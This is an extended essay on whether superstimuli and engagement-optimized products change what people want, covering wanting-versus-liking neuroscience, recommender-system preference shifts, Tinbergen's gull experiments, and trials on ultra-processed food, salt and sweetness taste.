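# Superstimuli and Engagement Optimization: Do Engineered Products Change What People Want?

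## What it means for a product to change what people want

A superstimulus, or supernormal stimulus, is an artificial stimulus that draws a stronger response than the natural stimulus for which the response evolved or was trained. The idea comes from the biologist Niko Tinbergen, whose experiments included birds that preferred artificial eggs to their own. Other writers have since applied it to snack foods, slot machines, social media feeds and AI-generated content. They often conflate the claim that such products draw more behaviour than the ordinary things they compete with and the claim that they change what people want. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a call for research on how AI systems affect people, it is evident that these systems change behaviour and less evident that they change preferences.

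A woman opens a video app after dinner, meaning to watch one video, and closes it after forty. Perhaps the app met a want she already had, because she enjoys cooking videos, usually finds too few good ones, and tonight found plenty. Perhaps it informed her. She had never seen anybody restore an old clock, and she loves watching it, as she would have in any earlier year. The app may instead have defeated her self-control by starting each video before she had decided whether to watch it. Or it may have changed what she wants, so that after months of use she likes a kind of clip she would once have turned down, even with a full and accurate description of it.

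All four evenings look the same to an observer. The last two possibilities are called a self-control problem and a preference shift. A self-control problem is doing more of something than one had planned or would choose in advance. A preference shift is a lasting change in what a person would choose, as opposed to a stronger response while the stimulus is present.

### Wanting and liking

In psychology, wanting is the motivational pull of a thing, which shows in the effort or time a person or animal spends to get it. Liking is the pleasure the thing gives. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) reported evidence that the two do not always rise and fall together. This contradicted the dominant theory of the 1980s, which held that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure and so drove pursuit. They used a toxin to destroy up to 99% of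 the dopamine in two reward-related regions of rats' brains. Rats with this kind of damage will starve beside available food unless fed artificially, yet the rats in the study still showed the normal facial signs of pleasure when sugar solution reached their mouths.

*Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward* (Wyvell and Berridge, 2000) describes an experiment that raised rats' wanting for sugar without raising their liking of it. The rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. In separate sessions they learned that a light meant free sugar was coming. On test days the experimenters injected amphetamine, which releases dopamine, into a small reward region of the brain called the nucleus accumbens, and switched the light on at intervals. The rats got no sugar during the test, and pressing the lever did not affect the light, so neither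 the taste nor the light could reward the pressing. The light made the rats press the sugar lever far more with the drug than without it; the reported increase reached 400%. The experimenters then gave other rats the same doses, put a bittersweet liquid in their mouths and filmed their faces. An observer who did not know which rats had received the drug counted tongue movements and paw licks, which go with sweet tastes, and gapes and head shakes, which go with bitter ones. The drug did not increase the signs of pleasure, and if anything they fell slightly.

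*Hyperdopaminergic mutant mice have higher "wanting" but not "liking" for sweet rewards* (2003) reports a similar result in mice with a mutation that raised dopamine between their nerve cells by 70%. They left the start box faster than ordinary mice and paused less on the way to a sweet reward, but showed no more pleasure when they tasted sugar.

The evidence in people is more scattered, but Robinson and Berridge (2024) collect some cases in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*. Patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, give milkshakes normal ratings even when they are apathetic about getting them. In one study, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of the drug or another for salt water. They said both buttons were worthless but still pressed the cocaine button more often.

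How far this applies to consumer products is disputed. The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls holds, in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, that the same specification of a reward produces both the work to get it and the feeling on getting it. Natural selection would favour this arrangement, since an animal that pursued things of no value to it would do badly. If he is right, wanting should normally track liking. The clearest separations described above also required a toxin, a drug injection or a mutation, and a video app involves none of these. The animal work shows that wanting can exceed liking, but showing that a given product has this effect requires evidence about that product.

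*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (Berridge, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of wanting, which helps explain the forty videos. Cue-triggered wanting comes in short peaks when a reminder of the reward appears. Considered wanting rests on memory and on what a person expects an action to bring. The peaks usually make the considered desire more urgent, but they can also pull a person toward something that she does not, on consideration, want. Much of what people call weak self-control fits this description.

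### What behaviour can and cannot reveal

A person's revealed preference is what her behaviour suggests she prefers. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) argues that online platforms rely heavily on revealed preference, inferring what users want from what they do. It gives the example of a party guest who finishes a bowl of potato chips almost without noticing. The host may conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, when the guest may be hoping that the host will put it somewhere else.

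The paper turns the chips into a model. It treats the user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one forward-looking, and takes the forward-looking one to hold her actual preferences. While she still wants more, each video gives her an average value of v. After each video there is a probability q that she does want more. Time has a cost, W, which is the worth of whatever else she would be doing for the length of one video. And after any video there is a probability p that the impulsive side simply carries on to the next one, whatever the forward-looking side would prefer. It follows that she wants 1/(1−q) videos on average and, once she has had enough, sits through a further p/(1−p). Her net gain from the evening is

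(v − W)/(1 − q) − W·p/(1 − p).

For example, with v = 5, W = 1, q = 0.9 and p = 0, she watches ten videos and gains 40. Now the platform changes its feed and she watches forty. If the new feed is better at keeping her interested, q has risen to 0.975 and she gains 160. If it is better at triggering her impulsive side, q is still 0.9, p is about 0.97, and she gains only 10, because thirty of the forty videos took up her time and gave her nothing, which lowers her gain by 1 each. Viewing quadruples in both cases. With a less valuable feed, say v = 3, the second case leaves her at −10, and a user who foresaw this would stay off the app. Kleinberg and his co-authors use this logic to explain why some of the heaviest users abruptly quit. The platform in their model wants only to make users happy, but it goes wrong because it treats viewing time as happiness.

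The model holds the woman's tastes fixed and assumes she knows how good the videos are on average, so the only explanations it can tell apart are self-control problems and satisfied wants. Separating all four explanations requires more measurements. The table gives invented figures for videos watched per evening on an app that introduces a new feed in February and withdraws it in April.

| What the new feed did | January, old feed | March, new feed | January, if she had known exactly what the new feed would offer | March, limit she sets the day before | May, old feed again |
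|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met an existing want | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 10 |
| Informed her | 10 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Defeated her self-control | 10 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Changed what she wants | 10 | 40 | 10 | 40 | 40 |

The January and March figures, which are the ones a platform sees, are the same in every row, so the rows differ only in the other columns. In May, the woman whose want the feed had met goes back to ten because good cooking videos are scarce again, while the woman who discovered clock repair knows what to search for.

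Most real users will combine these cases. Someone might set her limit at ten in March and still be watching thirty in May, because the new feed left her with a habit she never wanted. An experiment in *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) comes close to filling in two of the columns. According to Brookings' *Digital Addiction Evidence and Policy Implications*, the 2020 study included roughly 2,000 American adults and focused on six platforms: Facebook, Instagram, Twitter (now X), Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube. Temporarily paying people to use social media less had effects that outlasted the payments, which suggests habit formation. Letting people limit their own future screen time cut their use substantially, which suggests self-control problems, since a person with none would have no use for a limit. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song fit an economic model to these results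 and attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems. That figure depends on the model as well as the data, and the experiment was not designed to divide the remaining 69% among the other explanations.

Researchers can't observe what the user would have chosen in January with full knowledge, so to measure a preference shift they compare her with an estimate of how she would have changed anyway. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) uses as its baseline how her preferences would have changed without the recommender, the software that picks items for her. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes offering people the same fixed set of choices at different times and comparing their picks with the baseline. It then limits both the total shift a system may cause and the shift in any single step. Suppose she picks short clips in three of ten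 such choices in January and in six by May, while similar people without the app go from three to four. The app then accounts for two of her three extra picks.

Keeping the choices fixed matters because wants change for many reasons. Berridge describes rats that had learned to shrink from a lever because it signaled a mouthful of extremely salty water. After drugs made the rats short of sodium, they ran to the same lever and licked it, even though they had not tasted the salt again. Their need for sodium, rather than the lever, had changed what they wanted.

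### Asking people instead

A stated preference is what a person says she prefers when asked. Relying on it avoids the mistake of the host with the chips but brings other errors. The cocaine users sincerely described their choices, but the record of their button presses contradicted them. Allcott and his colleagues found that their participants were only partly aware of their self-control problems. A person may therefore fail to report a pull that is plain in her behaviour, or hold a judgement that she would state at once if asked but that her behaviour doesn't show.

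A better guide in principle is an endorsed preference, one that the person stands by on reflection, knowing how it arose. Endorsement is a kind of meta-preference, the term philosophers and computer scientists use for a preference about what one's preferences are or should become. *Recognising the importance of preference change* adds preferences about how one's preferences form, which can conflict with the others. For example, a person might be glad to love opera but resent having been tricked into it.

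This question matters in practice for AI because systems trained on human choices are also shaped by whatever influenced those choices, including earlier products and moments of weakness. *Recognising the importance of preference change* concludes that trying to align AI with human preferences is futile unless one also accounts for AI's power to change them.

### Four questions for each case

The chapters on particular products put the same four questions to each of them.

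1. Does the stimulus draw more behaviour than the ordinary thing?
2. Does the pull last after the stimulus is removed?
3. Does it alter wants for other things?
4. Would the person endorse the changed want?

Something is a superstimulus if it draws more behaviour than what it is compared with, and that could be true in every row of the table. The comparison has to be fair, because a feed on a phone draws more use than a book on a high shelf partly because the phone is closer.

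How long a product's pull lasts does more to narrow down the possible explanations. Berridge reports that in rats with raised dopamine, surges of wanting faded within a minute or so of the cue disappearing, even though dopamine stayed high. A very strong pull can therefore have no lasting effect. At the other extreme, Robinson and Berridge describe changes in the brain's response to addictive drugs that last for months or years after a vulnerable person stops taking them. Even when a pull lasts, information and habit remain possible explanations alongside a preference shift, so a large lasting effect does not by itself show that preferences changed.

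A product might also change how much a person wants other things. In the experiment by Wyvell and Berridge, the sugar light increased pressing on the sugar lever but not on the other lever, so its effect was narrow. If a product instead made everything else duller, the usual measures would count that loss as a gain. For example, if heavy use halved the worth of the rest of the evening for the woman who gained 10 from her forty videos, W would fall from 1 to 0.5. By the formula, her net gain from the app would rise to 30, even though the app was no better and the rest of her evening was worth less.

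Endorsement is the hardest of the four to establish, and it determines whether a preference shift is grounds for complaint. People sign up for music lessons and language courses in order to change their tastes. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues that a rule against any influence on preferences would be a mistake for feeds too, because in many situations users consent to it. *Constructive Alignment* likewise treats change as natural and limits its concern to shifts that are large or fast, that the system mainly drives, and especially those that leave the person worse off.

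It is hard to decide whether to rely on the woman's judgment of her new taste in January or in May. In January she has not yet lived with the taste and may underrate it. By May she has it, and having a strong enough taste may lead her to approve of it. This is why philosophers have proposed several tests for whether a want is a person's own, and why some writers on AI fear that a superhuman optimizer could corrupt people's values without their objecting. A researcher can at least ask her at both times and, in May, tell her how the feed chose what to show her. The case is fairly clear if her answers agree, but if they disagree, someone has to argue for one of them.

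## Gulls and oversized eggs: where the idea of a supernormal stimulus comes from

A herring gull chick begs by pecking at its parent's bill, which is yellow with a red patch on the lower half. The parent responds by regurgitating food. In the 1940s Niko Tinbergen studied which features of the parent a newly hatched chick responds to. The tests that he and his colleague Perdeck published in 1950 became the standard example of a supernormal stimulus.

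Tinbergen (1948), in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*, argued that innate behaviour depends on a few features of a situation, which he called sign stimuli, and that the animal ignores the rest. A robin defending its territory will attack a bundle of red breast feathers but ignore a complete stuffed young robin with a brown breast. An object can therefore trigger a response without looking much like what it stands in for. It may also carry the crucial features in a stronger form than any real parent or egg does.

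### Model heads and a striped rod

Tinbergen and Perdeck showed newly hatched gull chicks a series of model gull heads, each slightly altered. The chicks pecked more at heads with a long, thin bill than at heads with a normal one. They responded most strongly to a long, thin, red rod with three white rings near its pointed tip, which looked quite unlike a head. The result with the long, thin bill led Hailman to try such a bill on another species in *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*.

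The two men did not test their results statistically. Ross-Smith (2009), in a doctoral thesis, *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, used statistical tests in experiments with chicks of a closely related gull on an island in the Bristol Channel. For the main comparisons she hatched the chicks in an incubator, so they had never seen an adult, and counted their pecks at each model over 30 seconds. In one test, 31 chicks pecked an average of 21.7 times at the rod, a painted knitting needle, and 17.1 times at a flat card model of an adult's head. In a second test, with 22 chicks, she added the rod's features to the card head one at a time. The table gives the averages from that test.

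| Model | Pecks in 30 seconds |
|---|---|
| Ordinary head | 10.4 |
| Head with a thin bill | 10.5 |
| Head with a long bill | 11.1 |
| Head with a red bill and a yellow patch | 13.9 |
| Head with three white stripes on the bill | 17.1 |
| Striped red rod | 20.9 |

The stripes accounted for most of the rod's advantage, and the red colour probably came next. Length and thinness, which had made a difference in Tinbergen and Perdeck's experiments, added almost nothing. The separate gains from the four features sum to about 11 pecks, close to the rod's total advantage of 10.5.

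In a third test, with 22 more chicks, the rod drew 22.0 pecks and the ordinary head 20.1, a difference that chance could easily explain. The rod's score barely changed across the three tests, while the head's ranged from 10 to 20. Ross-Smith suggests that the chicks reached a ceiling, because the other models in this test each had three of the rod's four features. That explains why those models scored high, but not why the ordinary head did, since it had none of the four. The rod's advantage is real, but it varied from double the head's score to almost nothing, even with the same observer and the same kind of chick.

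More exaggeration did not always bring more pecking. Rods 1 mm thick drew 13.3 pecks, rods of 3 and 4.5 mm drew 18.6, and rods of 12 mm drew 15.7.

It is also unclear what the rod exaggerates. Tinbergen and Perdeck thought it resembled the parent's bill as a crouching chick sees it from below. Ross-Smith tested a model of the underside of the head and found it no better than the side view. She leans toward the idea that the rod looks like food, since the worms, insect larvae and small fish that suit young chicks can be thin, reddish and ringed. In earlier work she cites, chicks gave peeping calls when they saw model heads but were relatively quiet while pecking vigorously at rods. She could not rule out that the response is an accident of the chick's nervous system. If the food explanation is right, the rod should be compared with a worm rather than with the model heads used in the tests.

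### What Tinbergen's data sheets showed

The original evidence comes from 1937, when Goethe showed two newly hatched chicks a pair of stuffed gull heads. They pecked 66 times at the one with a red patch and 26 times at the one whose patch he had painted yellow. The red patch drew more pecks but was not necessary to trigger pecking, although Macmillan's biology textbook, in *Ethologists focused on the behavior of animals in their natural environment*, reports that it was.

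Tinbergen's own experiment, in 1947, tested chicks with cardboard heads that had patches of various colours in various positions. The chicks pecked more at a black patch than at a red one, according to a summary of the results that he left in Leiden. The summary later reached the biologist Carel ten Cate, according to a blog post by ten Cate's former student Machteld (2013).

Tinbergen put this down to a mistake in his method. He had shown the red-patched model more often than any other, so the chicks might have become used to it, and in later publications he adjusted the figures. According to the blog post *Taking science on faith* (2009), his account shifted over ten publications. By the end he was describing an experiment he had never carried out, in which every model was shown equally often. Ten Cate concluded that "a lot of small steps make a big one", according to a news report reproduced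 on the photo blog *Life in Newburgh on Ythan*.

ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues (2009), in *Tinbergen revisited*, then ran both versions with replicas of the original models. When they showed the red patch more often than the others, it was not the favourite, and the chicks' interest in it fell disproportionately. When they showed all the models equally often, red came first and the order of the rest stayed the same. Tinbergen's guess about his mistake was therefore right, although he had reported it as a finding. The preference for red survives, and the doubts about the data sheets concern the colour of the patch and leave the striped rod untouched.

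### Eggs and fish

In *Supernormal Stimuli*, the evolutionary psychologist Deirdre Barrett describes how Tinbergen, in the 1930s, offered plaster eggs to birds whose own eggs were little and light blue, with grey speckles. The fakes were huge, vividly blue and covered in black spots, and the birds chose to sit on them instead of their own. Greylag geese roll stray eggs back into the nest, and the textbook chapter *summary classic ethology* reports that they will do the same with a gigantic egg.

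The plaster eggs differed from real ones in size, colour and pattern all at once, so the preference does not show which feature the birds cared about. Gerard Baerends, a pupil of Tinbergen's, tested the features separately. In the 1950s and 1960s he made about 200 fake eggs, including glass, square and giant ones, and he and his students swapped them for real eggs in a gull colony on the Dutch island of Terschelling. According to the University of Groningen's *Baerends' eggs*, the gulls cared little about colour or dots. They ignored flat eggs and disliked square ones, but they worked hard to retrieve a square egg if it was big and had rounded corners.

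Female three-spined sticklebacks, a kind of small fish, show a similar bias toward size. When two dummy males circled on a carousel in rough imitation of courtship, the females followed the larger one more, even though it was 25% longer than the largest males in their population. They divided their attention between the two dummies roughly in proportion to size.

### Peak shift

Trained animals show a related effect called peak shift. If an experimenter rewards an animal for responding to a light of one colour but not to a light of a neighbouring colour, the animal often responds most in later tests to a colour it never saw in training. That colour lies slightly beyond the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one.

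A simple model reproduces this. Put the stimuli on a line, with the rewarded one at 0 and the unrewarded one at −1. Reward builds a tendency to respond, called excitation, which follows a bell curve of height 1 and width 1 centred at 0. Lack of reward builds a tendency to hold back, called inhibition, which follows a bell curve of the same width but height 0.5, centred at −1. The net response to a stimulus at x is

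R(x) = e^(−x²/2) − 0.5·e^(−(x+1)²/2).

At the trained stimulus, excitation is 1 and inhibition is 0.30, which leaves a response of 0.70. At x = 0.29, excitation is still 0.96 but inhibition is down to 0.22, which leaves 0.74. Farther out, excitation falls faster than inhibition, and at x = 1 the response is 0.54. The slope is zero when x = 0.5(x + 1)·e^(−(x+0.5)), which holds at about x = 0.29, so the response peaks there. Inhibition lowers the response at every x, but the new stimulus gets a stronger response than the trained one because inhibition lowers it less.

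Newly hatched chicks have had no such training, so learning cannot explain why they peck at a rod. Ross-Smith notes that some researchers still regard peak shift and supernormal responses as essentially the same, and she suggests placing them on a continuum from innate to learned. The arithmetic would be the same if natural selection had shaped the two curves. For example, if a gull's ancestors gained by sitting on eggs and lost by sitting on pebbles smaller than eggs, the gull might respond most to something larger than any egg.

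In either case, the animal's tendency to respond most strongly to a stimulus exists before it meets that stimulus. Training against the neighbour changed what the animal responds to, moving the peak from 0 to 0.29, and the new stimulus only revealed that change.

### The cuckoo chick

Experimenters made the rods and plaster eggs, but at least one supernormal stimulus probably occurs in nature. The common cuckoo lays its eggs in other birds' nests and leaves the hosts to raise the chick. Ross-Smith describes the chick as a natural supernormal stimulus, whose large, colourful gape and intense begging calls stimulate the hosts more than those of their own young. She cites work by Kilner and others in support, and refers readers to Noble and others for a contrary view.

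If the cuckoo chick is a supernormal stimulus, it differs from the painted knitting needle, which stays the same however the gull chicks react to it. A cuckoo chick that gets more food is more likely to survive and pass on its gape and voice, so over generations selection moves the signal toward whatever the hosts find hardest to resist. This can happen without anyone understanding the hosts' instincts. A product whose maker keeps only the versions that sell best is more like the cuckoo chick than the plaster egg.

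### Did the birds' preferences change?

In these experiments, artificial stimuli usually drew more responses than models of natural things. However, a model head made of card is a poor substitute for a live parent, and the rod's advantage over it was inconsistent.

None of the experiments removed a supernormal stimulus and tested whether its effect lasted. The limited evidence suggests that the response fades with repeated exposure. Ten Cate's chicks lost interest in the red patch when they saw it too often, and in one of Ross-Smith's tests, chicks pecked less at the third model they were shown than at the first. She thinks her chicks were getting used to the testing conditions rather than to the models.

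Effects on other wants are harder to judge. Ross-Smith compared 85 chicks that saw the rod alongside different sets of other models, and found no sign that the other models affected how much the chicks pecked at the rod. Whether a chick that has pecked at a rod then begs less from its parent is a separate question, and it matters more for the comparison with consumer products.

A gull cannot reflect on its wants, so it cannot endorse or reject them. A biologist can ask whether the response still does the job for which it evolved. Sitting on a plaster egg does not, because the egg cannot hatch, and in that sense the stimulus exploits the bird. The bird's preferences, however, need not have changed. Chicks straight from the incubator pecked at the rod without ever having seen one, much as the woman with too few good cooking videos would have watched forty on the first night if the app had offered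 them. The thesis found that chicks quickly adjusted their pecking with experience, but the extra pecking at the rod did not depend on such learning.

### Barrett's extension to people

Barrett argues that people now make supernormal stimuli for themselves. In her account, human instincts for food, sex and defending territory developed on the savannah, and sugary drinks, French fries, pornography, television and diatribes about menacing enemies now trigger them more strongly than anything there did. She counts these stimuli among the driving forces of obesity and the past century's wars, and thinks the concept is the most valuable thing the study of animal behaviour offers for understanding modern life.

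Some of her animal cases do not fit the concept. She begins with a fighting fish that attacks its reflection and a hen that keeps laying as the farmer takes her eggs. Both instincts misfire, but the reflection is no brighter than a real rival, and the hen is not responding to anything exaggerated. Her chickadees are better evidence because females preferred runt males wearing little pointed caps to naturally fitter males without them.

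In the animal experiments, researchers compared responses to an artificial object with responses to a more natural one. The natural counterpart of a sweet drink is fairly clear, but that of a television series or a war is much less so. Without a natural counterpart, calling something a supernormal stimulus means little more than that people respond to it strongly. The chicks' behaviour is also more innate. Chicks hatched in an incubator peck at red on their first day, whereas people take years to learn a taste for a particular drama or enemy, so the chicks are a weak guide to such tastes.

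Even if the analogy holds, it supports only the claim that products exploit wants people already have, because that is all the animal work shows. Barrett's remedy depends on this too. She says that people, unlike Tinbergen's birds, have a brain large enough to exercise self-control and override the instinct. That advice suits someone who eats more fries than she thinks she should. If a product had changed what she wants on reflection, self-control would not help, because she would have no wish to resist. Food gives the best chance of finding out whether products change wants in this way, because researchers can measure a person's taste for plain food before and after a period of eating engineered food.

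## Engineered foods and whether taste adapts to them

To decide how much salt to put in a soup, a food developer makes versions with different amounts of salt and asks many people to rate how much they like each one. In many foods, adding salt raises the ratings up to a point and lowers them beyond it. The level people like most is called the bliss point, a term associated with the market researcher Howard Moskowitz. Developers look for similar peaks in sugar and fat.

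The simplest curve with this shape is

L(s) = M − c(s − b)².

Here s is the amount of salt, b is the bliss point, M is the liking at the peak, and c sets how fast liking falls on either side. The loss grows with the square of the distance from the peak, so soup with 25% too little salt loses 25 times as much liking as soup with 5% too little. The Institute of Medicine's *Strategies to Reduce Sodium Intake in the United States* (2010), an expert committee report, contrasts foods with a sharp peak with foods with a broad one, where makers can cut a good deal of salt before anyone minds. The peak also differs from person to person, so any single recipe is a compromise.

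Salt changes other flavours too. In the studies the committee reviewed, it made soup seem thicker, hid metallic notes and suppressed bitterness. Sodium acetate, which is barely salty, made a mixture of sugar and a bitter compound taste sweeter, although it did not make sugar alone taste sweeter. A developer who takes salt out may therefore have to rework the whole flavour.

A bliss-point test shows how much salt people like in a soup on the day they taste it, but not how they came to like that amount. The committee reports that the bliss point moves with the amount of salt a person is used to, so a developer who matches it may be serving a taste that earlier soups created. Earlier eating can't explain the response to Tinbergen's rod, because chicks pecked at it straight from the incubator, before they had eaten anything.

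### Eating more without liking it more

In 2019, at the US National Institutes of Health, Kevin Hall and colleagues ran the best-known test of whether engineered food makes people eat more. They sorted foods with the Nova system, which is based on how much industry has processed them. Its most processed category, ultra-processed food, consists of industrial formulations of food extracts and additives, and includes sweets, breakfast cereals and mass-produced bread. These foods supply more than half the calories in the American diet, according to *Advances in Nutrition Science and Integrative Physiology*.

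Ten men and ten women with stable weight lived on a research ward for 28 days, spending two weeks on an ultra-processed diet and two weeks on an unprocessed one, in random order. They ate as much or as little as they liked. According to *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis*, the meals served on the two diets matched in total calories, calories per gram, protein, fat, carbohydrate, fibre, sugar and sodium. On the ultra-processed diet people ate 508 more kilocalories a day, nearly all from carbohydrate and fat. They gained 0.9 kg in two weeks, 0.4 kg of it fat, and lost 0.9 kg on the unprocessed diet. These figures come from *Ultra-processed foods consumption and health-related outcomes*, a review of randomised trials, which also criticises the researchers for not explaining who classified the foods or how.

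Participants rated the two diets as equally pleasant and equally filling, which is evidence against the obvious explanation that the engineered food tasted better. *Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing* instead proposes energy density (calories per gram) and eating speed. Hall's diets had the same energy density only when drinks were counted. Without drinks, the ultra-processed food was denser, and people also ate it faster. The two effects multiply, so someone who eats 20% faster, from food that is 20% denser, takes in 44% more calories in the same time.

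On this account, people overeat dense food because they don't notice the extra calories. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis* reanalyses the same meals and argues that people do respond to the calories in energy-rich meals. Hall designed the trial to test whether the diets had different effects and did not vary density or speed separately, so it cannot settle the dispute.

Eating more without enjoying it more seems like the separation of wanting from liking that Berridge and Robinson found in rats, but the trial didn't measure wanting. People could also overeat soft, dense food without wanting it more if they eat it too quickly for fullness to stop them in time.

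### Packaged food that meets the guidelines

Hall's participants lived on a ward for a short time and ate an ultra-processed diet that did not follow dietary guidelines. The UPDATE trial (Dicken, Jassil and colleagues, 2025, *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*) addressed all three limits. It recruited 55 overweight or obese staff of a London hospital, 50 of them women, who usually got about two-thirds of their calories from ultra-processed food. They were assigned to eat two diets at home for eight weeks each, in random order, with a four-week break between them. Both diets followed the British government's dietary guidelines. One consisted of dishes cooked from basic ingredients, and the other of ultra-processed products such as breakfast cereals and ready meals, in their usual branded packaging. The researchers delivered about 4,000 kilocalories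 a day, far more than most people need, and told participants to eat as much as they wanted. They never used the words "ultra-processed" or asked anyone to lose weight.

People lost weight on both diets, 2.06% on the minimally processed one and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. The difference is about one percentage point, or a little under a kilogram, but its confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 1.87, so the true effect could be small. The researchers were surprised that people lost weight on the ultra-processed diet, and attribute it to the participants' usual food, which fell well short of the dietary guidelines. Packaged food that meets the guidelines can evidently be better for weight loss than packaged food that does not, and the label "ultra-processed" is too broad to predict how much someone will eat.

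The gap in calorie intake between the diets was an estimated 327 kilocalories a day based on food diaries and about 170 based on changes in body composition. The diaries are weaker evidence because many participants never returned them. Both figures are well below Hall's 508. Density may again be a cause, because the ultra-processed diet was denser.

Taste may have mattered more here than on Hall's ward. Participants rated the minimally processed diet lower for flavour, delivery and preparation, and ten people dropped out while eating it, compared with none on the ultra-processed diet. Yet cravings fell more on the minimally processed diet. After eight weeks on it, people reported better control over cravings than after eight weeks on the ultra-processed diet, weaker cravings for savoury food and less difficulty resisting a food they had named in advance as one they craved. Cravings for sweet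 food also fell more, but chance could explain that difference.

These are reports from people who could see what they were eating, collected while they were still on the diet. The reports suggest that eating plainer food can make people want rich food less, even when they find the plainer food less tasty. It is unknown whether the cravings returned once participants went back to their usual diet.

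Most other trials are smaller or shorter. *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk* reports that trials had between 10 and 55 participants and lasted from two days to eight weeks. In one of them, Hamano and colleagues gave people each diet for a week. Participants gained 1.1 kg more on the ultra-processed food and chewed it fewer times per bite.

### Salt

Weight and calories do not show whether people's tastes have changed. Mary Bertino and colleagues tested this in *Long-term reduction in dietary sodium alters the taste of salt* (1982). Young adults rated soups and crackers at several salt levels, first for two months on their normal diet and then for five months while keeping themselves on a low-sodium diet. On the low-sodium diet, the salt level they liked best fell in both foods, and the crackers began to taste saltier to them. The preferred level did not fall in a control group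 that ate as it pleased.

The group was very small, but later work supports the result. In *Effect of dietary sodium restriction on taste responses to sodium chloride* (1986), Blais and colleagues followed adults with normal blood pressure for a year. At the start, people on the low-sodium diet salted a cream soup to 0.72%. By week 24 they salted it to 0.33%. They also rated soup with little salt higher than before and very salty soup lower. The change was complete after about three months, since people added similar amounts at weeks 13, 24 and 52. A developer testing that soup on them would have found a bliss point about twice as high at the start of the diet as at week 24.

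People's taste for salt can also increase. In a later study by Bertino and colleagues, people put on a saltier diet came to like more salt in their food, according to the Institute of Medicine.

An experiment that failed to produce the shift helps explain it. Beauchamp, Bertino and Engelman (1987), in *Failure to Compensate Decreased Dietary Sodium With Increased Table Salt Usage*, fed eleven students in a hospital research unit and halved the sodium in their food for ten weeks. The students could use a saltshaker freely and did not know that the staff were weighing it. They put back less than 20% of the missing sodium, and their total intake fell by roughly half, as much as in the studies where taste had changed. Yet their preferred level of salt did not change. The researchers favoured the explanation that salt sprinkled on the surface of the food still gave the students plenty of salty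 tastes. If so, the bliss point depends mainly on the saltiness a person tastes and very little on the amount of sodium in the body. That would make this kind of change different from the one in Berridge's salt-starved rats, which came from a bodily need.

The students' result has other possible explanations. Unlike the people in earlier studies, they did not choose their own food, and eleven students is a small sample for concluding that nothing changed.

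Survey results are more mixed than experimental ones. *Salt taste perceptions and preferences* compared 24 adults in their twenties with 24 aged 60 to 75 and found that their liking for salt in chicken broth was unrelated to the sodium in their diets. Many things besides taste determine how much salt a person eats, including who cooks, so eating more salt could still change a person's taste for it even if the correlation across people is weak.

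The main gap in the evidence is what happens after a low-salt diet ends. *Strategies for Reducing Salt and Sugar Intakes* describes a "permanent shift" in taste within 4 to 12 weeks of starting one, but Blais and colleagues showed only that the shift lasts as long as the diet does. The Institute of Medicine states that nobody knows how long the shift persists afterward or how well it withstands a temporary return to salty food. Because taste adjusts to both increases and decreases in salt, someone who resumes her old diet will most likely regain her old taste.

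### Sweetness

Several health agencies assume that people's taste for sweetness adapts in the same way. The World Health Organization advises people to make their whole diet less sweet, and Health Canada warns that regularly eating sweet foods can lead to a preference for them.

*Impact of Nutritional Intervention on Taste Perception* describes how Wise and colleagues tested the idea with a design close to Bertino's. Everyone ate normally for a month, then one group cut its intake of simple sugars by 40% for three months while a control group did not. In the fifth month both groups ate whatever they liked. Each month they rated vanilla puddings and raspberry drinks with different amounts of sugar. The low-sugar group came to find sweet things more intense, but their liking for them did not change, and in the final month they went back to eating as much sweet food as before.

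*The Sweet Tooth Trial* (Čad, Mars and colleagues), the largest trial so far, randomised 180 healthy Dutch adults to three diets for six months. The researchers supplied about half of each person's food and varied how much of it was sweet, whether from sugar, sweeteners, fruit or dairy. They told participants that the study concerned the colour, taste and texture of food, and only 9% guessed its real purpose. The groups' diets differed less than the researchers had planned.

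| Group | Share of supplied food that was sweet | Planned share of calories from sweet food | Actual share, months 1 to 6 | Change from before the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7% | 10–15% | 14.3% | down 6.1 points |
| Regular | 35% | 25–30% | 20.7% | almost none |
| High | 80% | 40–45% | 27.0% | up 3.9 points |

At each visit, participants tasted three familiar and three unfamiliar foods, each at five levels of sweetness. The researchers included unfamiliar foods, such as tamarind cake and elderflower custard, to measure a general liking for sweetness and not just a taste for particular products. Liking changed similarly in all three groups, as did the share of sweet food people chose at a breakfast buffet, the total calories they ate there, and their weight. Four months after the diets ended, all three groups were again getting about 20% of their calories from sweet food.

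The result is solid for the low group, whose intake of sweet food fell by about 30%. It is weaker evidence about heavy exposure, because the high group refused to eat as much sweet food as the plan required and raised its intake by only about a sixth. The participants were also mostly slim and well educated, and people who already drink several sugary drinks a day might respond differently.

Critics have also questioned the trial's funding. In *Industry-funded study of the week*, the nutrition scholar Marion Nestle (2026) lists the American Beverage Association, the International Sweeteners Association, Cargill and Unilever among the funders. The researchers had to follow the advice of an independent steering committee but not that of the industry partners. They had also registered their analysis plan and did not know which group was which when they first analysed the data, so a funder would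 have had trouble biasing the result. Funders can still influence which questions researchers ask. Nestle also argues that sugar is worth limiting because it supplies calories without nutrients. The trial does not contradict this, since it kept calories per gram similar across the diets and tested only whether sweet food increases people's taste for sweetness.

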